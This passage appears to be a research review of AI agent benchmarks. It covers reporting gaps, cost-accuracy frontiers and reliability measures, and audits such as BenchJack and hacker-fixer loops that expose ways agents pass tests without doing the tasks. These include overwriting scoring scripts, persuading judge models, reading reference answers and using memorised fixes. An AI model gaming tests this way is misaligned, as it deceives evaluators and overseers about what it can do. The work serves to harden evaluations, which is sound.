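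Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. They compared their estimates of model ability with rankings from four other benchmarks. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average agreement was 0.789, compared with 0.463 for a simple average of HAL scores. The comparisons covered only 6 to 20 models each, and the improvement was not statistically clear on any single benchmark. Strong agreement would not rule out cheating, because a model that exploits weak tests wherever it finds them would also rank too high on the other benchmarks.

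## What published results leave out: setup, cost and consistency

Two published reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe spending an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still not knowing which score to cite. One team had used the official scaffold and the other its own. The official scaffold's version label had also come to refer to different code in the meantime.

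### How much papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then audited the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight were agent benchmarks, and four were older ones in which a model answers a question or writes a short program. They scored each paper on five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Field | What the audit looked for | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
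|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used, version of the verifier | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | Scaffold version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact container | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | A count for each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
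| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the agents. None identified its container by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the container's contents. Several gave a label instead, which can later point to a different container. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20, partly because it tested models without a scaffold. The paper on the AgentBench benchmark scored highest of the eight, at 0.70, and was the only one with a full count of how its agents failed.

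In this small pilot, one auditor did all the scoring in a single pass. Two papers did not load properly, so the auditor scored them from their abstracts and code repositories. The scoring also looks inconsistent in places. MBPP, one of the older papers, got full marks for cost because it reported the computing used for training, while SWE-bench reported training time for one model and scored zero. If MBPP also scored zero, the older benchmarks' average would fall from 0.66 to 0.59. The finding that the agent papers lack running costs is more reliable than the size of the gap between the two groups.

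The audit found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that evaluation software should record the missing details automatically, because stricter reviewers can't recover information that was never written down.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey that covers results as well as the papers that introduced benchmarks. It combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%.

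For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no other score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Those cases may not be typical, because organisations choose which results to repeat. The data also come from a shared repository, which may omit some settings given in the original reports. The survey includes every kind of benchmark, and agents have more settings to report than a model answering questions.

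Missing details matter less when someone has tested all the models in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of HAL's nine benchmarks had such comparisons for at least four of the models they evaluated. They found no earlier AssistantBench results for any of those models, and most earlier results on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, came from models working without tools.

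### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with three models in three scaffolds, propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card", a seven-layer description of the scaffold and its limits. The right-hand column shows the entries for the full scaffold from their experiment.

| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Container, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
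| Tool | Tools, their descriptions, error messages | Only relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summarising, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, older steps summarised, five relevant steps retrieved |
| Scheduling | Control loop, stopping, retries, rollback | Three tries after a tool failure, return to one of the last three saved states |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs, last ten states kept |
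| Verification | Checks on the agent's work | Self-checks, output checks, detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects, human approval | Tools restricted to an approved list |

The card describes the scaffold but not the model's settings or the cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template includes both, along with the benchmark version, the date and counts of each type of failure. The software writes it as a small file at the end of each run. They provide patches of about 30 lines that add it to two existing scaffolds. A leaderboard could require the file with every submission. Their checking program catches missing fields and wrong data types, but it would accept implausible values, such as a temperature of 999.

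Zhang and colleagues prefer disclosure to requiring everyone to use one scaffold. They accept locked-scaffold comparisons, but argue that any standard scaffold suits some models better than others and that companies will keep competing on scaffolds anyway. That is realistic, but disclosure achieves less than a controlled test. If two cards differ in five layers, a reader learns that the scores aren't directly comparable, but not how much each difference affects them. A developer could also try twenty scaffolds and publish an accurate card for only the best one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not solve this.

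Even the proposal's own example omits network access, one of the details that the card requires. Neither the short card nor the longer specification for the full scaffold mentions it, though a reader would need it to judge whether an agent could have looked up the answers.

### What official bodies ask for

Official guidance has begun to address these issues. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark tests of models and agents. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft, calls its practices preliminary and voluntary, and asked for comments by the end of March. A companion report, AI 800-3, covers statistics. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting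 results can confuse different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty.

The draft calls on evaluators to document their settings, including the number of attempts per task, estimate uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for each task as well as the total, and it lists the release of transcripts (logs) as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the source for these points, supports them but recommends going further. It calls for NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. It also recommends tests with reworded instructions and altered environments. The commenters developed the measures they recommend, but their distinction between precision and consistency is sound, because an average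 can be precise without showing how often the same request will fail.

Nine national governments and the European Union need a common approach to compare their tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a guide from their joint body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises always scoring every model the same way. Prompts and settings may differ if the goal is to find the most that each model can do. Evaluators who adjust their setup should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If the developer with twenty scaffolds followed this advice, its records would show all twenty.

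The guide does not cover agent evaluations. It says that many of its practices apply to them, but it refers readers elsewhere, including to AI 800-2, for advice on scaffolds, containers and reliability. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out more general principles for all evaluators and describes its proposals as consistent with both guides. None of these documents enforces reporting for agents, but a leaderboard could do so immediately by refusing submissions with missing details.

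### Accuracy against cost

Once evaluators record cost, they can plot it against accuracy and look for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of agents that offer the best accuracy for a given budget. Suppose that four agents run the same benchmark:

- Agent A costs $10 and solves 40% of the tasks.
- Agent B costs $20 and solves 45%.
- Agent C costs $30 and solves 60%.
- Agent D costs $60 and solves 58%.

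Agent D is not on the frontier, because C is both cheaper and more accurate. No single agent beats B on both measures, but a user could send a random half of the tasks to A and the other half to C. This would cost $20, the same as B, and solve 50% of the tasks on average, which is more than B solves. Kapoor and colleagues allow such mixtures when they draw HAL's frontiers, so only A and C would be on the frontier here.

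Zhang and colleagues published costs for their nine combinations of model and scaffold, though they did not draw a frontier. Adding the costs changes how the pass rates from the earlier section look:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% for $12.54 | 56.5% for $13.86 | 65.5% for $21.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% for $34.19 | 58.5% for $22.19 | 63.5% for $23.05 |
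| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% for $24.29 | 59.0% for $30.45 | 60.5% for $33.83 |

GLM-5.1 in the full scaffold scored higher and cost less than all six combinations with the other two models. The cost-score frontier therefore consists only of GLM-5.1 in its three scaffolds, although the models had seemed nearly equal on pass rate alone. A more elaborate scaffold isn't always more expensive. GPT-5.4 cost about 48% more in the minimal scaffold than in the full one, probably because the minimal scaffold sends the model a history that grows with each step.

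This frontier could easily change. GLM-5.1's two-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the full scaffold is well within the noise, and its cost advantage depends on current prices. GLM-5.1 used 24.5 million tokens in that scaffold, while GPT-5.4 used 10.0 million. If the frontier were based on tokens instead of dollars, GPT-5.4 in the full scaffold would join it, and GLM-5.1 would stay on it only in the full scaffold.

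Kapoor and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in HAL's results for 2025 models. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it ran on when they measured cost in dollars, and for three when they measured it in tokens. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. Buyers need current dollar costs, but token counts let readers recalculate those costs when prices change.

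Higher spending often brought little or no gain in accuracy. The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 30%, against 27% for o4-mini, but cost about five times as much. On Online Mind2Web, the two agents described earlier differed by two points in accuracy but ninefold in cost. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven benchmarks. However, a very cheap model can be on the frontier despite a low score, so only the upper part is useful to someone who needs high accuracy.

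Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The results suggest that extra reasoning gave these models no dependable benefit, but they don't establish that it did harm. If the setting made no difference, about half of the comparisons would go each way, and HAL ran most combinations only once. The "high" setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 tokens.

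### The same task, more than once

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task will pass five independent attempts in a row with probability

$$0.9^5\approx0.59.$$

An agent that scores 90% on a benchmark might pass five attempts in a row on anywhere from about 59% to 90% of the tasks. The share is 59% if the agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task, and a user who needs it to work every time would then be disappointed about 41% of the time. It rises to 90% if the agent always solves the same 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Only repeated runs can show where an agent falls in this range.

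A user can learn which tasks the second agent can't do and give those to someone else, but this doesn't work for the first agent, whose failures are random.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups. *Consistency* concerns repeated runs of the same task, and *robustness* concerns reworded instructions, tool failures and changes in the environment. *Predictability* is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and *safety* is whether it breaks rules and how much harm that could do. Their measure of consistent outcomes is

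$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where T is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if the agent passes all or none, 0.36 if it passes four, and 0.04 if it passes three. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure means little without the pass rate next to it. Five attempts are also few. An agent whose results were pure coin flips would average 0.2, not 0.

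They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 TAU-bench airline tasks. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. Other runs used five rewordings of the instructions, a 20% probability of random tool failures, or changed names and data formats.

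Over those two years reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on TAU-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models' confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they did not get noticeably better at telling which of their answers were right.

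The broken TAU-bench tasks show that a bad verifier can distort these measures as well as accuracy. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Nearly every agent's predictability improved when the researchers dropped those tasks.

The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, so another scaffold might change the results. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Consistency (C) can't stay low as accuracy approaches 100%. At an average success rate of 90%, for instance, C can't be lower than 0.64, so the gap between capability and reliability matters most for agents that are good but far from perfect.

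### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested how far newer models had closed this gap on easy questions. The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools. The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16.

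To estimate this without asking each question more often, they count how many sets of four answers, drawn from the six, are all correct. If a model got five of the six right, the estimate for that question is

$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}=\frac{5}{15}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

The strict measure is the product of the results for the four questions in a family, averaged over the families. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict one.

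Randomness explains only part of the drop. If the top five models had made errors independently and at the same rate on every question, they would have got all 16 right only about 60% of the time. They did much better because their errors clustered in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. Those failures reflect something the model couldn't do, such as reading a particular picture. Repetition alone would not have exposed them in the strict score, but the related questions in the family did.

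These figures probably overstate how often the models would fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. The benchmark also tests models alone, so agents may be more or less reliable.

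More reasoning clearly helped here, unlike in HAL's comparisons. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 63.1% to 80.5%. Its chance of getting at least one answer in a family right stayed close to 100%, so an evaluator who used only that measure would have seen no benefit.

### The case for one number

Reporting all this makes results slower to compare and costs more. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an average success rate gives developers a clear target. But with a dozen measures, every company can advertise the one it leads on. HAL's mostly single runs cost about $40,000, so running everything five times would have cost roughly $200,000 and, as the statistical studies found, done little to make the average more precise.

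Combining the measures into one score still requires someone to choose the weights. Rabanser and colleagues weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally in theirs. They leave safety out because an average would hide the catastrophic behavior of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The right headline number depends on how the agent will be used. A programmer who checks every suggestion may be happy with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, while a company that lets it issue refunds unsupervised may not be. A leaderboard can still rank agents by one number if its maintainers explain what the number is for and publish the settings, costs and results for each task alongside it. Most of that information costs almost nothing to publish once the evaluation harness records it. Repeated runs are expensive, but evaluators can limit the cost by repeating only a sample of the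 tasks.

### Which measurements help to expose gaming

A full description of the setup lets readers see whether cheating was possible. If the card shows that the agent had access to the internet and the project's later history, readers know it could have found the official fix, but not whether it did.

Cost can reveal that a developer got a high score by making hundreds of attempts and submitting the best. It is much less useful for detecting an agent that looks up answers, because that may cost less than solving the tasks. Such an agent could be more accurate and cheaper than every agent that solves the tasks, which would make it the only one on the accuracy-cost frontier. A suspiciously low cost for a passed task may be a good reason to read the log, but easy tasks also cost little.

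Identical repeats don't help against memorised answers either, because the model can give the same answer every time. Rewording the question may not be enough, since the model may still recognise the task and the old answer is still correct, so the variation has to change the right answer. As an example of what this can reveal, Kelly and colleagues report that in 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle when the question had changed an important detail.

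Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variations of their tasks, partly because agents can't look up answers to tasks that didn't exist before. But good variations take work to produce. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families of questions, each with an original that most people could solve and variations on it. They discarded 115 of these families after finding ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, grading problems or variations that changed the nature of the task.

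New variations also fail to stop an agent that attacks the verifier. An agent that replaced the scoring script with one that always reports success would pass however often the evaluator repeated, reworded or altered the tasks, and at very little cost. If it also said it was certain of passing, it would get a perfect score for predictability, because that measure compares the agent's confidence with the verifier's verdict. Of Rabanser and colleagues' twelve measures, only the two for safety check the agent's actions against a list of rules, and they would catch this agent only if the list prohibited tampering with the score.

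## Audits that test whether a benchmark can be passed without doing the task

Before anyone ranks agents on a benchmark, an auditor can test it by trying to get full marks without doing any of the tasks. If the auditor succeeds, a high score is not enough to show that an agent can do the tasks.

The simplest audit uses an agent that does nothing. TAU-bench's airline tasks include customer requests that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests and leave the database unchanged, but an agent that sends empty replies also leaves it unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

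### A checklist for designers

Zhu, Jin and colleagues drew on cases like this to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the verifier accepts an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. The checklist therefore covers correct work that is rejected as well as unearned passes. Its items include keeping the answers away from the agent, clearing leftover data between tasks, and providing an automatic solver to show that each task is possible.

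Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in the reporting of results in all ten. KernelBench, in which agents write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests tried too few kinds of input. For CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, using the checklist reduced an overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

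A person has to work through a checklist for every benchmark and again for every revision. The checklist also records each weakness separately, although several minor ones can combine into a serious one.

### BenchJack's eight classes of flaw

In May 2026, researchers at Berkeley released BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to do this kind of audit. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) first reviewed known incidents and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. They also wrote a 30-question checklist of safeguards.

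| Class | The flaw | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent works in the same environment as the verifier and can alter it | Run the scoring somewhere else |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference answers | Keep them out of its environment |
| Code execution | The scoring software runs the agent's text as code | Treat everything from the agent as data |
| Persuadable judge | A judging model may obey instructions in the agent's answer | Mark off the agent's text and add rule-based checks |
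| Weak text matching | The verifier accepts text that merely contains the right words | Require near-exact matches for short answers |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The verifier checks something easier than the task, or skips a check | Run an agent that does nothing on every task |
| Misplaced trust | The scoring software believes reports that the agent could have changed | Copy the agent's work out and check it independently |
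| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need, such as the open internet | Grant only what the task requires |

BenchJack works in three stages. It first sets up the benchmark, finds the scoring code, and maps every point where something the agent controls reaches that code. It then checks for the eight classes of flaw, with help from ordinary code-scanning tools, and records the location and severity of each flaw it finds. Finally, it writes an exploit, a program meant to get the highest possible score without doing any task.

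The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to an agent in a normal run. BenchJack then runs the exploit, and the benchmark's own verifier scores it, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how serious the flaw is.

Wang, Li and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, MLE-Bench, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld, WebArena, NetArena and AgentBench. BenchJack produced a working exploit for each, and the exploits scored close to 100% on nine. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task. Its exploit passed every task in the database portion.

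The audit found 219 separate flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is. Isolation failures were fairly rare, for example, but one of them could make every task exploitable. The near-perfect scores are better evidence, because BenchJack confirmed those exploits by running them, while many of the listed flaws would be harmless on their own.

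### Why patches failed on some benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues next paired BenchJack with a second coding agent that patches the benchmark. After each patch, BenchJack audits the benchmark again and tries to write a new exploit. The loop stops when BenchJack fails to write one or when the remaining flaws can't be fixed without a redesign.

One round of patches blocked almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After two more rounds, the share on all four was under 10%, down from near 100% before patching, and on WebArena and OSWorld it was zero.

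SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit even after patches. In the benchmarks that resisted repair, the agent and the scoring software typically shared an environment or even the same running program. A patch can protect one file or command, but an agent that controls the environment can interfere with something else. Fixing this requires redesigning the benchmark so that scoring happens out of the agent's reach.

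The figure of under 10% comes from the benchmarks that were easiest to fix, because Wang, Li and colleagues chose these four after seeing how well the first patches worked. The loop's stopping rule also depends only on exploits, so a verifier that rejected every attempt, including legitimate ones, would satisfy it.

### Adding a solver

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) address that problem in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* by using a third agent to solve the task honestly. Each round has three steps.

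1. The *hacker* gets up to three tries at passing the task without doing it.
2. The *fixer* studies a successful exploit and edits a copy of the verifier to reject it.
3. The *solver* attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edited verifier replaces the old one. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The solver first gets up to four tries at each original task, and only the tasks it solves go on to the first round. Unlike an agent in a normal evaluation, the hacker may read the verifier's code, so a fairly weak model can find flaws that a stronger one might discover without the code. Tasks that use the same scoring software also share fixes.

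On KernelBench, Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the hardened verifier. Zhong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 15 strategies from public reports and collected 133 attacks. The original verifier accepted 62% of them and the hardened one accepted none. The success rate of attacks made without hints fell from 76% to 0%. All of these attacks were on a single task, but KernelBench's tasks share one verifier, which makes this less of a weakness.

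The KernelBench run also showed, by accident, why the solver matters. To save effort, Zhong and colleagues had replaced it with a fixed reference solution. That solution did not submit code in the standard way shown in the task instructions, so it still passed when the fixer blocked the standard method along with the exploits. Under the final verifier, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 98% to 0%. Zhong and colleagues obtained their headline result only after having the fixer relax two of its defences, which restored honest passes to 98% while attacks stayed at 0%.

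A test on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks used a real solver and found a smaller effect. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, and that of attacks using published strategies fell from 50% to 39%. The honest pass rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. One successful solver shows only that some honest solution still passes, so a fix can still reject others. In a task about repairing a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which rejected solvers that had legitimately changed the model's objective.

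A successor study, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), used better safeguards. It first moved the verifier into a separate container and copied over only the files the verifier needed. Each later fix had to pass a review, a replay of known honest solutions and a fresh attempt by a solver. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, moving the verifier cut the success rate of unhinted attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 69.9% to 30.1%, and the later fixes cut it to 12.1%. The rate of honest passes fell slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%.

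This supports the Berkeley team's diagnosis, since changing the design stopped many attacks that patches alone could not. But when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, 63.1% of its attacks still succeeded, down from 99.3%.

### Why estimates of exploitability differ

Zhong and colleagues also measured how common exploitable tasks are. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to find shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections. The models had the task description but not the verifier's code. At least one model succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, at least one succeeded on 13 of 89 tasks.

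BenchJack's exploit passed nearly all of Terminal-Bench. This is compatible with the other study's result because BenchJack analyzed the scoring code for one weakness that would work on every task, while the models in the other study had to find an exploit for each task without seeing that code. The counting method may also matter. Zeng and colleagues put the figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 at 47 of 89. Both papers report the same total of 3,632 successful exploits, so much of the difference may come from how they assigned those exploits to tasks.

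The share of tasks found to be exploitable also depends on the strength of the attacking model. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) had models attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and counted a task as exploitable if a model's patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the original programmer's fix. Claude Sonnet 4 exploited 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited 57.8%. Both models were shown part of the original fix and told not to copy it. Without seeing it, Sonnet 5.5 exploited 32.0%. A rate of exploitable tasks is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports which model attacked and what it could see.

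An agent trying to cheat can also solve the task by accident. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the original fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" turned out to be that fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the correct one. To guard against this, Zhong and colleagues used a model to judge 4,848 passing attempts, and it classed 75% of them as exploits. They then checked 49 of the exploitable tasks by hand and found no mistakes. Rajan instead runs each patch alongside the original fix, which is more objective but can count harmless differences as exploits.

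### Tests that reject correct work

Auditors can also check for the opposite error, in which a correct solution fails. Shi and colleagues did this when they selected the 82 hard tasks for Harbor-Index. They started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models passed in at most a third of their attempts. An AI auditor reduced these to 307, which 14 human reviewers then examined. Shi and colleagues report that the reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

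In one SWE-bench Pro task, the tests required particular internal labels and wording for log messages that the instructions never mentioned. In a task from CRustBench, where agents translate programs into the language Rust, the verifier rejected correct translations unless they used one hand-written set of function definitions. The one-third figure applies only to tasks that strong models usually failed, which are more likely to be broken, so the share across whole benchmarks is probably much lower.

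OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, has the same limitation. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks. OpenAI found that 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular implementation, and another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out. One task in the second group came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. Its description mentioned only one of the bugs, but its tests covered all three, so models often made the fix they had been asked for and still failed.

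OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, but this may miss problems in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

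Two groups have since repaired SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. In one task, the instructions implied that a program should report the name "Sample.app", but the tests expected "Sample", so the engineers added the missing rule to the instructions. When a test was wrong, they generally discarded the task.

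To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix tried to solve the task from the new text alone. The rewrite was accepted only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Someone who already knows the expected answer may not notice that the instructions leave something out.

Not all of the 480 changed tasks were necessarily unfair to begin with. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to grading files, often to stop the verifier from running unrelated tests. The engineers also rejected the automatic auditors' findings on 45 of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round.

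The other repair, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, refined 102 tasks that public reports and outside audits had identified. According to Dan and colleagues, its developers checked the changes by running models on the tasks. This is cheaper than hiring engineers, but a model that remembers the official fix could pass a task even if the instructions are incomplete.

Automatic auditors can search for such defects on a larger scale. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes one that checked 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15. ScienceAgentBench's authors confirmed 12 of the problems it found in their benchmark. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied another auditor to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2, 58% of its findings strictly matched repairs that the benchmark's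 maintainers had made independently. The auditor's true accuracy may be higher, since the maintainers had not fixed everything, but the flagged 25.7% are best treated as tasks to check.

Fixing a test automatically is harder than finding a fault in it. In Rajan's experiment, a model wrote tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the original programmer's correct fix. Tests added carelessly to stop unearned passes can easily fail correct solutions.

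### How broken tasks hide a solved benchmark

If B of a benchmark's N tasks reject correct work, an agent that solves everything honestly can score at most

$$\frac{N-B}{N}.$$

OpenAI's reviewers found 82 flawed tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If none of those tasks were passable, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. If all of the leader's passes were on sound tasks, it had already solved about 97% of them, so the small rise may reflect how little room was left to improve rather than a slowdown in the models.

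Real agents pass some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the issue never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning referred to that option's presence in a later version of Django. A score higher than the valid tasks alone allow can therefore be a sign of memorisation. About 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, but its best score is 80.3%, so agents were passing some broken tasks there too, perhaps because some of the tests were too lenient.

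On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. The best agents have essentially solved the benchmark, although its old scores suggested otherwise. However, Dan and colleagues found some of the defects by studying the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the repairs could slightly favour those two models over models whose failures nobody examined.

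Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed the tasks their auditor had flagged. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and the ranking of some models changed. Broken tasks do not explain every low score, however. The best system still solved only 28% of Harbor-Index after Shi and colleagues had removed or repaired the broken tasks they found.

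A fairer benchmark can still be too lenient. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-bench Pro and found that 23 accepted a wrong patch. This is less surprising given that the engineers who repaired it made instructions match the tests and discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests, but added a new check to only one task.

### What an audit can't show about a ranked agent

An exploit proves that an agent can get full marks without doing the task, but not that any agent on the leaderboard did so. These auditors told their agents to cheat and often let them read the scoring code. An ordinary agent has different instructions and less information, and may find it easier to solve the task than to break the test. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, arguing that only recorded runs can show which exploits models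 used.

In Rajan's results from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the share of tasks that could be exploited was much higher than the share of passing patches confirmed as wrong. Attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8%), while reviews by other models confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models as wrong (0.9%). The two rates are not fully comparable, because the patch reviews skipped tasks that had already been fixed or excluded, and these may have included the most exploitable ones. Both rates are also minimums.

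Wang, Li and colleagues reply that reviewers of recorded runs can find a flaw only after an agent has used it, and that automatic detectors of cheating are unreliable. A stronger agent may also exploit a weakness that today's agents ignore. These are good reasons to audit a benchmark before its release, but they don't justify subtracting the share of exploitable tasks from an agent's score. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a benchmark is secure, since a better attacker might succeed.

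Hardening a verifier also does not stop developers from cheating. Zhong and colleagues point out that a developer who controls how the agent runs can give it the correct answers, which will pass even a flawless verifier. Detecting this requires the agent's full log and the code of its scaffold.

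## Reviews of recorded runs: how often passes are unearned

Kapoor and colleagues found the leaked tasks in TAU-bench's official scaffold, mentioned earlier, only when they searched the logs, after spending about $1,000 on the runs. The leak was not apparent from the scores, because a model that has seen some of the answers just looks more capable.

### What HAL's logs contained

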